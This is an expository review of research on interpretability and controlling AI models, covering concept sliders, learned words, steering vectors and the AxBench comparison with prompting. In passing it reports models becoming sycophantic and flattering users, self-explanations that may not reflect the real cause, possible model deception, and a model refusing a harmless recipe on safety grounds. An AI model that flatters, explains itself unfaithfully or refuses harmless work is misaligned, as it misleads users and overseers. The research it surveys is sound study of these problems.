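Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, offer a way to test whether a person and a model share a concept. They also think that controlling a model requires a communication channel and agreement on what each concept means. Their test ignores the scores themselves, which are arbitrary, and looks at how they change. For any change to the input that raises the person's score, the model's score should rise too:

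if person's score(before) < person's score(after), then model's score(before) < model's score(after)

Suppose the builder of the supportive chatbot thinks replacing a compliment with a kind question makes a reply warmer. If the model's warmth score falls instead, the model's concept of warmth differs from the builder's. Such a mismatch could explain why training on warm replies also made models more sycophantic, although nobody has shown that it does.

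Hewitt and colleagues think a good new word has to be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would be too specific, while "thing" is too general. Their words would describe a model in less detail than tracing every calculation in the network, but in more detail than testing only its inputs and outputs. People could combine the new words with ordinary ones, for example by using a new word for answers the model would rate as good along with the word "short" to request an answer that is both.

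The argument supports the need for a shared vocabulary better than the need to read activations. In Hewitt and colleagues' demonstration, the model learns each new word from examples of preferred and rejected answers. They also ask why, if researchers had already found a model's concept of safety, safety teams at leading companies wouldn't be using it instead of, or alongside, collecting better training data. They mean this as a warning against seeing human concepts everywhere in models, but it is also consistent with the track record of training by example.

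### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

Chess gives the clearest evidence for the two circles. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found many close correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations.

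In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), including Kim, looked for concepts that only the machine had. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out sequences of moves. In each position, the search selects one line of play and rejects others. The researchers looked for a direction in the network's activations along which the selected line scored higher than the rejected ones at each step, with the score calculated in the same way as a trait score. Unlike Karny and colleagues, who had to decide in advance to look for empathy, they did not have to name a chess concept first.

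The researchers had some reason to expect new concepts in AlphaZero. They ran thousands of positions from its games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions that each set of activations covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857.

To find which directions were useful for teaching, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program less than a fifth of the time. They trained it on positions that illustrated a concept and tested it on other positions that illustrated the same concept, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

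Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. One grandmaster improved from 0 to 5 correct out of 12. The others improved from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47% afterward.

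In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The extra move helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the black king's position. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't advanced. One grandmaster described another of AlphaZero's plans as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

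The results are encouraging but limited. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. Performance improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may just have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think grandmasters do that anyway. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to settle this.

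The study is good evidence that a machine can have useful concepts that experts lack, and some evidence that experts can learn them. It shows less about whether people need new words. The researchers found the concepts by reading activations but taught them through examples, and could not put them into words without oversimplifying. They also used the concepts to teach grandmasters about chess, not to control AlphaZero.

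Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position: Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem*, regards this kind of teaching as part of interpretability. Ayonrinde argues that a good explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable to the person and well communicated, and that most mechanistic work concentrates on faithfulness. The paper proposes using a model's representations to teach people new concepts, either before they receive an explanation or through a Socratic exchange. People would then have to adapt to the model as well as the model to them, which requires more of them than typing into a text box normally does.

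### Scale and plain language as alternatives

Hewitt and colleagues doubt that larger models will close the gap between human and machine concepts on their own. The overlap has grown as language models have gone from barely coherent paragraphs to good poems and working code, and further training might make the two sets of concepts coincide. But they point out that a meaningless word in a prompt can still change a model's answer drastically, for reasons nobody can follow. They also expect the gap to widen again once machines surpass people, because people do not yet have the concepts behind abilities they lack.

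*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. It examined a chess model that plays at grandmaster level. The model's early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. This compares layers within a single model, so it cannot show what happens as models grow. The prediction also seems more plausible for chess than for consoling someone who has lost a job. A language model learns from a great deal of human writing about such conversations, and it is not clear what superhuman consolation would be.

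A second objection is that existing words are enough, because people can always describe a new concept by combining old ones. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but argue that a long description is a poor substitute for a word. Their example is the word "house". Without it, people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse".

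This reply concedes a lot, because if a description always exists, a limited vocabulary makes control slow and awkward but not impossible. A user who needs a concept only once may prefer to describe it in a paragraph. The argument is more convincing for concepts that nobody has managed to describe, such as AlphaZero's.

Hewitt and colleagues are just as sceptical that a complete map of a model's circuits would solve the problem. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still don't understand the worm well. So someone can hold the understanding view and still agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott that nobody needs to trace every part of a network.

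### Painting with trees and doors

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gave the first convincing demonstration that people could edit a picture through a model's internals. It examined generative adversarial networks, or GANs, the leading kind of image model before diffusion. The GANs in the study turned a list of random numbers into a picture of something, such as a church. They accepted no description, so a user could not ask in words for a church without trees.

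Each unit in one of the GAN's middle layers produces a coarse map of the picture, with one number for each region. To find the units related to trees, the researchers used a second network to label the objects in each generated picture. They then compared the area where a unit was strongly active with the area the trees covered:

match = area in both / area in either

If a unit is active over 100 pixels, the trees cover 120 and the two areas share 80, the match score is 80/140, or about 0.57. Real matches usually scored lower. One unit in a GAN that generated images of dining rooms matched tables of many shapes and colours with a score of 0.34.

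A match shows only that a unit and an object appear together. To find out whether the units cause the object to appear, the researchers forced a set of them to zero, then to a high value, and measured the difference in the finished pictures:

causal effect = trees with the units on − trees with the units off

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, switched off the 20 of 512 units that best matched trees. Across 10,000 pictures of churches, this removed 53.3% of the tree pixels and left the buildings intact. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been.

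The researchers turned this into a painting program called GAN Paint. A user picks a button such as "door" or "dome" and brushes over part of the picture, and the program switches on the 20 units for that object in that region. The GAN fits the object to its surroundings, so the same 20 units produce a heavy door in a stone wall and a small one in a hut. As with a steering vector, only the program's makers needed to know about the units.

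On the project's web page, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) warn that the program "does not always do what you want". Switching on the door units in the sky or on a tree usually has no effect, because later layers suppress the door. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but only shrank the tables and chairs. Bau and colleagues suspect the GAN had learned that a conference room always has chairs. Like the refrigerator's dials, the buttons had clear labels, but their effects depended on the rest of the system.

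Users of current image models can get many of the same edits as GAN Paint by asking for them. GAN Paint shows that internals can provide a control where no other exists, but it doesn't show that they provide a better one.

Repairing faulty pictures is harder to do with a description alone. Some units in the GAN regularly produced ugly distortions, and a person could find 20 such units in about ten minutes by looking at the pictures in which each unit was most active. Bau and colleagues switched these units off without retraining the model. On a standard measure of distance from real pictures, the affected pictures' score fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Human judges thought the repaired version was more realistic 72.4% of the time. Switching off 20 random units instead had almost no effect.

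### Inspecting, steering and editing

GAN Paint was an isolated tool for one kind of model. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh et al., 2026) proposes that designers build interfaces from models' internal representations more generally, much as earlier designers used windows and icons. A user could *inspect* the representations without changing them, *steer* them by degrees, or *edit* them with a targeted change.

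To map the possible tools, Huang and colleagues describe each one along four dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to GAN Paint and to TalkTuner, a dashboard from Viégas and Wattenberg's laboratory that shows users what a chatbot's activations imply about them and lets them change those inferences.

| Dimension | Options | GAN Paint | TalkTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction: what the user does | Inspect, steer, edit | Inspect, edit | Inspect, steer |
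| Target: which internals the tool reaches | Activations, components, circuits, parameters | Components | Activations |
| Referent: what those internals represent | Concepts, computations, user information, behaviour | Concepts | User information |
| Purpose: what the tool is for | Understanding the mechanism, making sense of a subject, supporting decisions, auditing, control | Control | Control, auditing |

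Components are parts of the network, such as a single attention unit. Circuits are small groups of connected parts that carry out a behaviour, and parameters are the weights. Choosing one option from each row gives 240 combinations, though some make little sense. For example, Huang and colleagues rule out steering the weights.

Existing tools cover little of this space. Huang and colleagues list eleven and find that only three serve lay users: TalkTuner, Karny and colleagues' Neural Transparency, and a later version of it that updates during a conversation. Most of the others are for researchers and auditors. Some choices behind the count are debatable, since it leaves out GAN Paint, which anyone can use, but tools for the public still seem scarce. At least one of the four people who wrote the proposal also worked on each of the three lay tools, so the evidence that such tools are possible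 comes from a small group of people.

Huang and colleagues also imagine tools that nobody has built. In one, called Latent Mirror, a user notices that an assistant keeps suggesting low-salt recipes and short walks. The tool traces the pattern to an inferred chronic illness, shows the single remark about a symptom that led to it, and lets the user suppress the inference and compare the replies. Without the tool, a better prompt would help little, because the user would not know what to correct. A company could use the same readings to target its advertising, and Huang and colleagues want users to have a legal right to see, correct and delete them.

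### What lay users ask for

The proposal's own account of what the public wants fits poorly with the view that users must understand a model's internals. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that lay users generally prefer signals of the model's confidence, and the context behind an answer, to an understanding of its internals. These users want to know when to trust the model and to have control over their own conversations. Viégas and Wattenberg likewise say that only extensive experimentation can show which readings of a model's internals would be useful to people.

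This is a bigger problem for Ayonrinde's proposal, which asks people to learn new concepts, than for a dashboard with a few simple dials. But a confidence signal may not require interpreting activations. Huang and colleagues cite research suggesting that showing users a model's token probabilities could bring their confidence closer to the model's.

Token probabilities would not help the user who plans to resign and open a restaurant, because a model can assign a high probability to every word of an undeserved compliment. A dial that measured flattery might help, if engineers could build one that worked. The user would want to know the reading and whether it was reliable, but probably not which activations produced it.

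## New words and sliders learned from examples

A builder may recognise warmth without flattery, and even collect examples of it, but have no short way to ask for it. Several methods turn examples into a new control, usually a word to type or a slider to drag, and leave the original model unchanged. These methods suggest a middle position in the dispute, because people can make a control by showing examples, as supporters of the specification view recommend, and the control can let users express something they could not express before, as supporters of the understanding view hope. The methods were first used with pictures, which often contain things that are hard to describe.

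### A word for one particular mug

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced *textual inversion*, which teaches an image model a word for a specific object from three to five photographs. For each word in a prompt, the model looks up a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The researchers added a made-up word, S*, and gave it the embedding of a rough description, such as "cat" or "sculpture", as a starting point. They then trained only this embedding, using plain sentences such as "A photo of S*" and the same kind of noise-prediction loss as ControlNet. After about two hours of training, a user could ask for a photograph of S* on the beach or an oil painting of S*.

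To compare the learned word with ordinary language, the researchers paid people to describe an object from four photographs, well enough for an artist to recreate it. Some descriptions ran to 12 words and others to 30. Pictures made from the descriptions looked less like the object than those made with the learned word, and the model was worse at putting the object into new scenes. People who ranked the pictures reached similar conclusions in 1,200 questionnaire responses. This is some of the best evidence that a long description can be a poor substitute for a learned word.

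A learned word captured the general character of an object better than its exact shape, and the model could not place two learned objects side by side. Gal and colleagues also found that an embedding further from those of ordinary words could reproduce the object more closely but worked less well with the rest of the sentence.

### Sliders in the weights

A word can name an object but is less suited to saying how much of something a user wants. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, learned an adjustable change to an image model's weights:

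new weights = old weights + strength × learned change

This resembles a steering vector, except that it acts on the weights. The learned change is *low-rank*, meaning it is the product of two thin tables of numbers. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights, a rank-4 change needs 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The user sets the strength of the change with the slider.

To make an age slider, the researchers trained the change to imitate a combination of the model's own predictions:

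target = prediction("person") + η × (prediction("old person") − prediction("young person"))

Here η sets how strongly training pushes towards old age. The model's responses to the two prompts serve as the examples, so nobody has to collect pictures or inspect activations. But the difference between "old" and "young" may include other traits the model associates with age. In one test, the slider often changed a person's race or gender as well. The researchers computed the difference separately for several races and added the results, which cut a measure of this interference from 0.36 to 0.10.

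For qualities that are hard to describe, such as the size of someone's eyes, the researchers trained sliders on pairs of pictures. The eye slider scored 1.75 on a measure of change in eye size, close to the 1.84 in its training pairs, while textual inversion scored 0.81. People also judged 150 pictures made with another slider and 150 made without it. That slider reduced the share of pictures with distorted hands from 62% to 22%, so the model could evidently draw better hands than it usually did.

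*SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later automated the search for useful sliders. The researchers generated about 5,000 pictures from a single prompt, such as "picture of a monster", used a second model to find the main ways the pictures differed, and trained a slider for each. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this method examines only the model's outputs. People found sets of pictures made with these sliders more useful than the original model's 66% of the time. *FreeSliders* (2025) extends sliders to sound and video.

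The sliders still do not always change the picture smoothly. In *SliderEdit++*, Zarei, Nag and colleagues (2026) tested several recent methods on 285 editing tasks and found that a small movement could suddenly change a person's hair colour, and that one slider could disturb what another controlled. They attribute the jumps in their own earlier method to its training, which specified the picture only at the two ends of the slider. They now pick two positions at random and train the model's prediction halfway between them to match the average of its predictions at those positions. Together with other changes, this raised the overall score by 18.5% over the best competing method. The researchers fixed the problem by specifying the desired output more fully, but they chose the new specification by thinking about how changes to weights pass through the layers.

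### Teaching a language model a word

Hewitt and colleagues applied a similar method, *neologism learning*, to a small language model, Gemma 2B. They argue that people and machines lack words for some of each other's concepts. Their method adds a word to the model's vocabulary, gives it the embedding of an existing word, and freezes all the model's other weights. The training data are requests that contain the new word, each with a preferred reply and a rejected one. Training adjusts the word's embedding until requests that contain it tend to produce replies like the preferred ones.

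The loss depends on how much training has changed the probability of each reply:

gain = log(probability now / probability before training)

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of preferred − gain of rejected)) − log σ(β × gain of preferred)

The first term rewards a wider gap between the two replies. Alone, it would let both replies become less probable as long as the rejected one fell faster, and in early experiments this made the model's text degenerate. The second term prevents that. If β is 0.2, the preferred reply's gain is −2 and the rejected reply's is −4, the first term falls from 0.69 to 0.51, but the second rises from 0.69 to 0.91, so the total loss goes up.

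If a request does not contain the word, the model handles it exactly as before. This is an advantage over fine-tuning a chatbot on warm replies, which can change its behavior in every conversation.

In the first experiment, on length, the researchers took 700 requests and asked a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, for replies of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. They told it how many words to add or cut until it got the length right, then used the corrected reply as the preferred one and its first attempt as the rejected one. The new word replaced "ensure" in the instruction "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words". On the test requests, Gemma never reached the required length with "ensure", but did so much more often with the new word. The training targeted only length, however, and a sample tiramisu recipe is long enough but lists ladyfingers among the ingredients and never uses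 them.

A second word was meant to make replies more varied. For each request, Gemini wrote several replies, each different from the ones before, and the word was trained with the latest reply preferred to the previous one. The researchers then asked Gemma to pick a number from 1 to 9 and calculated its chance of guessing a secret number within a given number of tries. Picking at random gives a chance of 1 − (8/9)ⁿ after n tries, or 69% after ten. Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% after a hundred tries. Adding the learned word raised that chance substantially. This is a toy problem, but the word was trained on ordinary requests, not guessing games, so its effect carried over to a new task.

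The third word was supposed to carry information from the model to people. Gemma wrote seven replies to each of 50 requests and rated them from 1 to 5. The word was trained to favor the highest-rated reply over the lowest-rated one, so it came to stand for what Gemma rated as good. When requests later used the new word to ask for an "extremely" good answer, the replies averaged 3.8 on Gemma's scale. When they asked for an "extremely not" good answer, the average was 3.2, and one reply refused to give a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds. Nobody had trained the word with "not", so it seems to have combined with ordinary English. But the difference is modest, and anyone could have sorted the ratings to learn that Gemma rates refusals low.

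### Asking the model what the word means

People can learn more from a new word by asking the model to define it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and short answers, in a newer model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. On average, a word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual replies and the training examples. The flattery word closed all of it, and the weakest word, for long answers, closed 36%.

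The researchers then asked Gemma what the words meant, although its training had included no definitions. Gemma described the replies produced by the word for wrong answers as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers call such a description a *self-verbalization*. They test it through *plug-in evaluation*, in which they replace the learned word in a request with the description and check whether the model behaves the same way.

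For the longer descriptions, Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and a second model condensed the answers into an instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 25% for the first synonym that Gemma gave. The 83% may overstate how well Gemma can describe itself, because its answers also displayed the behaviour they described. The researchers suspect that in one case the second model based its instruction on the displayed behaviour instead of the description.

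Some synonyms worked even though no person would have chosen them. Gemma generated "lack" as a synonym for the learned word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also gave much shorter replies. The synonym was useful for control even though Gemma's explanation, that the learned word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", was nonsense.

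Many of the other synonyms seem to reflect the embedding from which training began. The new word for using "like" as often as possible started with the embedding of "single", and Gemma gave its synonyms as "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". Asking for a "solitary" answer barely increased the use of "like". The synonyms may describe words with nearby embeddings quite well without describing what the new word does.

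The chatbot's builder might train one word for warmth and another for flattery, then ask for warmth without flattery. Nobody has tested that pair, but Hewitt and colleagues tested negation by asking for answers that were not flattering, or that did not show some other learned concept. The replies still moved on average about a quarter of the way towards the concept. Training the words in more varied sentences, some containing "not", reduced this shift to about a tenth.

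### When an ordinary sentence works as well

The researchers made the flattery examples by telling a model to flatter the user as much as possible, an instruction any user could type. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared learned words with the instructions used to make their examples, using Mistral 7B. For short answers, the learned word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the learned word closed 69.2% and the instruction closed 85.7%. When they used both learned words at once, the score for child-friendliness fell to 23.4%.

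The learned words also beat fine-tuning, even though they required training only 4,096 numbers rather than 3.4 million. But Park and colleagues did not look for the best fine-tuning settings, and some of the fine-tuned model's replies repeated the same text until they hit the length limit.

Users can also put examples in the prompt. In tests by Hewitt and colleagues, ten examples closed 46% of the gap for Gemma and 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over five concepts. With a more capable model, examples in the prompt may therefore provide most of the benefit of a learned word without any training.

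Learned words have a clearer advantage for concepts that are hard to state. The same researchers trained a word for replies to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference reply. Few people could write an instruction that produces such replies. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the word and 28% with five examples in the prompt. When the researchers asked for a reply that was also short and full of numbers, the combined score was 0.48 with learned words and 0.39 with examples. For short replies alone, the examples worked better, with 92% success compared to 74%.

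Later projects use learned words as building blocks. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) proposes words for new skills that a model could combine with its existing ones without any change to its weights. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trains words for behaviours such as answering in French, along with a special word for "and" that joins them. The embedding for French is fairly close to that of the ordinary word "French", with a cosine similarity of about 0.5. The embedding for "and" has no close match in the vocabulary, and its nearest neighbours have a similarity of about 0.1. This is a small piece of evidence that no single ordinary word can express some useful instructions.

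### A model that teaches its user

In neologism learning, a model explains one word. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a model should explain itself more generally, over a long conversation. In *agentic interpretability*, the model works out what its user already knows, offers explanations without waiting for the right question, and adjusts them as the user learns. The user gradually understands the model's behavior better.

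One of their imagined examples extends the experiment in which grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves. In it, a chess program that can talk detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play. The program might then introduce a concept called "super_chess_37", give the player suitable puzzles and answer questions about them.

One objection is that the model's explanations may be wrong. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces an explanation in a separate calculation after giving its answer, and nothing guarantees that this calculation uses whatever led to the answer. Suppose a user asks the supportive chatbot why it praised the restaurant plan, and it cites the user's catering experience. The real cause could have been the user's excited tone. A transcript can't show whether the model used that cause in producing the explanation but didn't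 mention it, or didn't use it, so finding out requires looking inside the model.

Models' self-explanations seem to contain real information, though not enough for a user to rely on any particular one. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) finds that rewording a situation can change a model's report of its own state without changing the state itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave models' self-explanations to other models that had to predict the first models' behaviour. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, and the best corrected about a third of the wrong ones. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models trained on a fixed set of explanations could track later changes in their own behaviour that the training had not covered.

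Kim and colleagues largely accept the objection where the stakes are high. They recommend inspecting internals directly when a model might be deceptive, because conversation could miss important behaviour. They also suggest questioning a model while researchers switch parts of it off, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A false explanation would then have to match what the researchers could see. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the result depends on the path each conversation takes, so other people can't easily reproduce it.

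Plug-in evaluation avoids part of this problem by testing whether a description works as an instruction, not whether it is true. That is enough for someone who wants shorter answers, but not for the user with the restaurant plan, who wants to know why the chatbot praised it.

### A handle without an explanation

Learned words mostly support the view that specifying the desired output is enough to make a control. The examples supply the word's meaning, so nobody has to find a circuit or inspect an activation. The word also enters the model the same way as the rest of the prompt. Training a word requires access to the model's weights, however, so users of a closed commercial model can't add their own unless the company lets them.

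The benefit to users better supports the view that steering requires understanding a model's internals. Someone who types the learned word S* can ask for a particular mug in any number of scenes, which a paragraph of description did not achieve. But as with a steering vector, even the person who made it may not know how the model's later layers produce the effect.

Reading a model's internals can still help people find the examples. Gandikota and colleagues found units in an older face generator that controlled features such as the width of one side of the face. They turned each unit up and down, collected the resulting pictures, and used them to train sliders for a newer model. Without the units, pairs of faces that differed only in the width of one side would have been hard to obtain.

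A learned word can also fail on the behaviour that the chatbot's builder cares about. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, used one to keep bad habits in training data from spreading. Developers sometimes train a model on bad examples under a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model shows less of it without the prompt. Any user can bring the behaviour back by typing that prompt, so the researchers replaced the prompt with a learned word and removed the word before release. Given the English prompt, a model trained on reckless sports advice gave misaligned answers 32% of the time under the usual method and 0.1% under theirs. For sycophancy, the English prompt worked better. One model endorsed users' wrong answers 17.7% of the time after training with the English prompt and 27.4% after training with the learned word, hardly better than the 29.8% it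 reached with no protection.

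## Do controls that act on internals work better than prompts and training?

Sharkey and colleagues expect that understanding a model's mechanisms "would permit better human control over AI behavior". If they are right, controls built on that understanding should beat prompts and fine-tuning in a fair test, one that sets the same goal for every method and deducts marks for damage to the reply. Prompting clearly won the first large tests. Steering methods have since matched it on some models and beaten it on a few, mostly because researchers found better ways to train these methods.

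### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench*, the test that most later work uses. Each task starts with a short description of a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model has to carry out an ordinary request and work the concept into its reply. For example, a reply to a request for a packing list should be a usable list that mentions the bridge.

The researchers steered two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about two and nine billion weights. They intervened on two layers of each model and used 500 concepts per layer, taken from automatically generated labels for sparse autoencoder features. For each concept they assembled 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without, for less than a cent.

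To test prompting, the researchers had a language model write an instruction for each concept and placed it in front of the request. They also tried three kinds of fine-tuning, which changed all the weights, trained a small low-rank change to the weights (LoRA), or trained a low-rank change to the activations (LoReFT). Each steering method added a single direction to the activations, taken from a difference of averages, a probe, a sparse autoencoder feature, or training on examples. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, trained one direction to both detect and produce the concept.

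A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for answering the request and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

A reply with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any mark is 0, the whole score is 0, so a good packing list that doesn't mention the bridge scores 0, as does a page that only repeats the word "bridge". For the steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best one using five requests and tested it on five others.

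The table gives the average steering scores of the main methods. It also gives their scores for detecting a concept in a text, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Fine-tuning of all weights (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
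| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Vector trained at a fixed strength | 0.026 | 0.912 |

Prompting also gained the most from a larger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one. ReFT-r1 scored close to prompting on the smaller model but far below it on the larger one.

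LoReFT, which came second in AxBench, changes the model's activations, but Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning because it learns the change from examples and nobody has to work out what the activations mean. AxBench therefore suggests that researchers do better to learn the change from examples of the wanted output than to look for a direction that represents the concept, but it doesn't show that changing activations works badly.

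Wu and colleagues accept that the sparse autoencoders did poorly at least partly because the automated labels for their features were often shallow, describing single words when a feature stood for something broader.

### Encoding, editing and decoding

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, reached a similar result independently. They treated four interpretability methods as versions of one procedure:

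features = encode(activation)

new activation = decode(edited features)

The methods included sparse autoencoders, probes, the *logit lens* and the *tuned lens*. The logit lens applies the model's last step to the activations of a middle layer, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues added a way to convert the scores back into activations, so that a person could raise the score of "yoga" and return the result to the model. The tuned lens does the same with a learned correction.

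The researchers chose ten topics that are easy to check for, including coffee, chess, snow and yoga, and wrote 210 open-ended prompts in which almost any topic could come up, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" They tested four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama3-8b. An edit counted as successful if the topic appeared in the next thirty tokens. Another model rated the coherence of each text, and its ratings agreed fairly well with people's (correlations of 0.71 to 0.94).

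The two lenses did best among the four methods, bringing in the topic about 50% and 60% of the time while keeping coherence near its normal level. Telling the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the four. That comparison excludes GPT-2 small because it has no instruction tuning. The autoencoders did poorly partly because, again, their labels were inaccurate. For example, a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes represented beans, and raising it brought up coffee only some of the time.

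Prompting also generally did better on three more complex goals: religious speech, gendered language and replies in French. The logit lens could not be used for French, since its features are single tokens and no token means "write in French". *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a forum report on a commercial steering tool called Auto Steer, likewise found that it was hard to keep text coherent when steering through features.

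### Turning up a feature until the text breaks

The best-known demonstration of steering looks much more impressive than these scores. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. Turning this feature up made the model's replies centre on the bridge (Anthropic, *Golden Gate Claude*). Anthropic briefly let the public try the altered model. When Willison (2024, *Golden Gate Claude*) asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

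The demonstration shows that a feature can have a strong and recognisable effect, but not that it gives better control than a prompt, because anyone can instruct a chatbot to mention the bridge in every reply. The model would also score lower on AxBench if mentioning the bridge in an answer about pelicans meant the answer was no longer useful.

A made-up example with three numbers shows why strength is a problem. Suppose an activation is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. The first two numbers carry the user's request, and the feature for yoga points along the third. Adding 3 units of the feature, or 0.6 times the activation's length, gives (3, 4, 3). The model rescales each activation before using it. Scaled back to length 5, this one is about (2.6, 3.4, 2.6), which keeps most of the information about the request. Adding 6.5 units, or 1.3 times the original length, gives about (1.8, 2.4, 4.0)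 after rescaling, so the request is weaker and the yoga feature dominates.

Bhalla and colleagues published examples of text produced by changes of those two sizes. With a steering vector for yoga at 0.6, Gemma named the wellness author Deepak Chopra as its favourite scientist, then described seven years of yoga practice. At 1.3, it began an account of a beginners' class without mentioning yoga, then repeated the word "initially" until it ran out of tokens. At full strength, every method produced repetition, but only the two lenses produced repeated words related to the topic.

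The useful range of steering strengths can be narrow. Anthropic tested 29 features at strengths from −20 to 20 and measured how accurately the model answered general-knowledge exam questions. Accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range.

Extreme strengths can also give a misleading idea of what a feature means. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* accepts that the bridge feature corresponds to the bridge when it is very active. But Anthropic's own automated measure rated the typical text that activates the feature, even weakly, as irrelevant to the bridge.

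### Why reading and steering come apart

In AxBench, probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for producing one. Bhalla and colleagues' probes identified every topic with 100% accuracy but still steered poorly. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call this the *predict/control discrepancy*, meaning that the direction that best predicts a property is often not the one that best changes it. The TalkTuner dashboard's probes had the same problem.

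Some of the discrepancy is unsurprising, because probes only detect correlations. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest a further cause, which is that attention may leave copies of the same concept in several places. In their hypothetical example, a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's information to the current token's:

new activation = current token + A × previous token

The matrix A changes the copy's direction, which keeps it separate from the original. The activation can then contain two directions for toxic language, one for the current word and one for the previous word.

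Suppose the first of two numbers records how toxic the current word is, and the second how toxic the previous word was. Researchers train a probe only on the last word of each prompt, which is always something harmless like "the". The first number is always 0 there, so the probe learns to use the second and predicts very well. Now suppose the toxicity of the next word the model writes is

0.9 × first number + 0.1 × second number

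If the activation is (3, 2), the result is 2.9. Someone relying on the probe would set the second number to zero, which only lowers the result to 2.7, while setting the first to zero lowers it to 0.2. Wattenberg and Viégas call their analysis speculative, but it shows how an accurate probe can still lead someone to change the wrong part of the activation.

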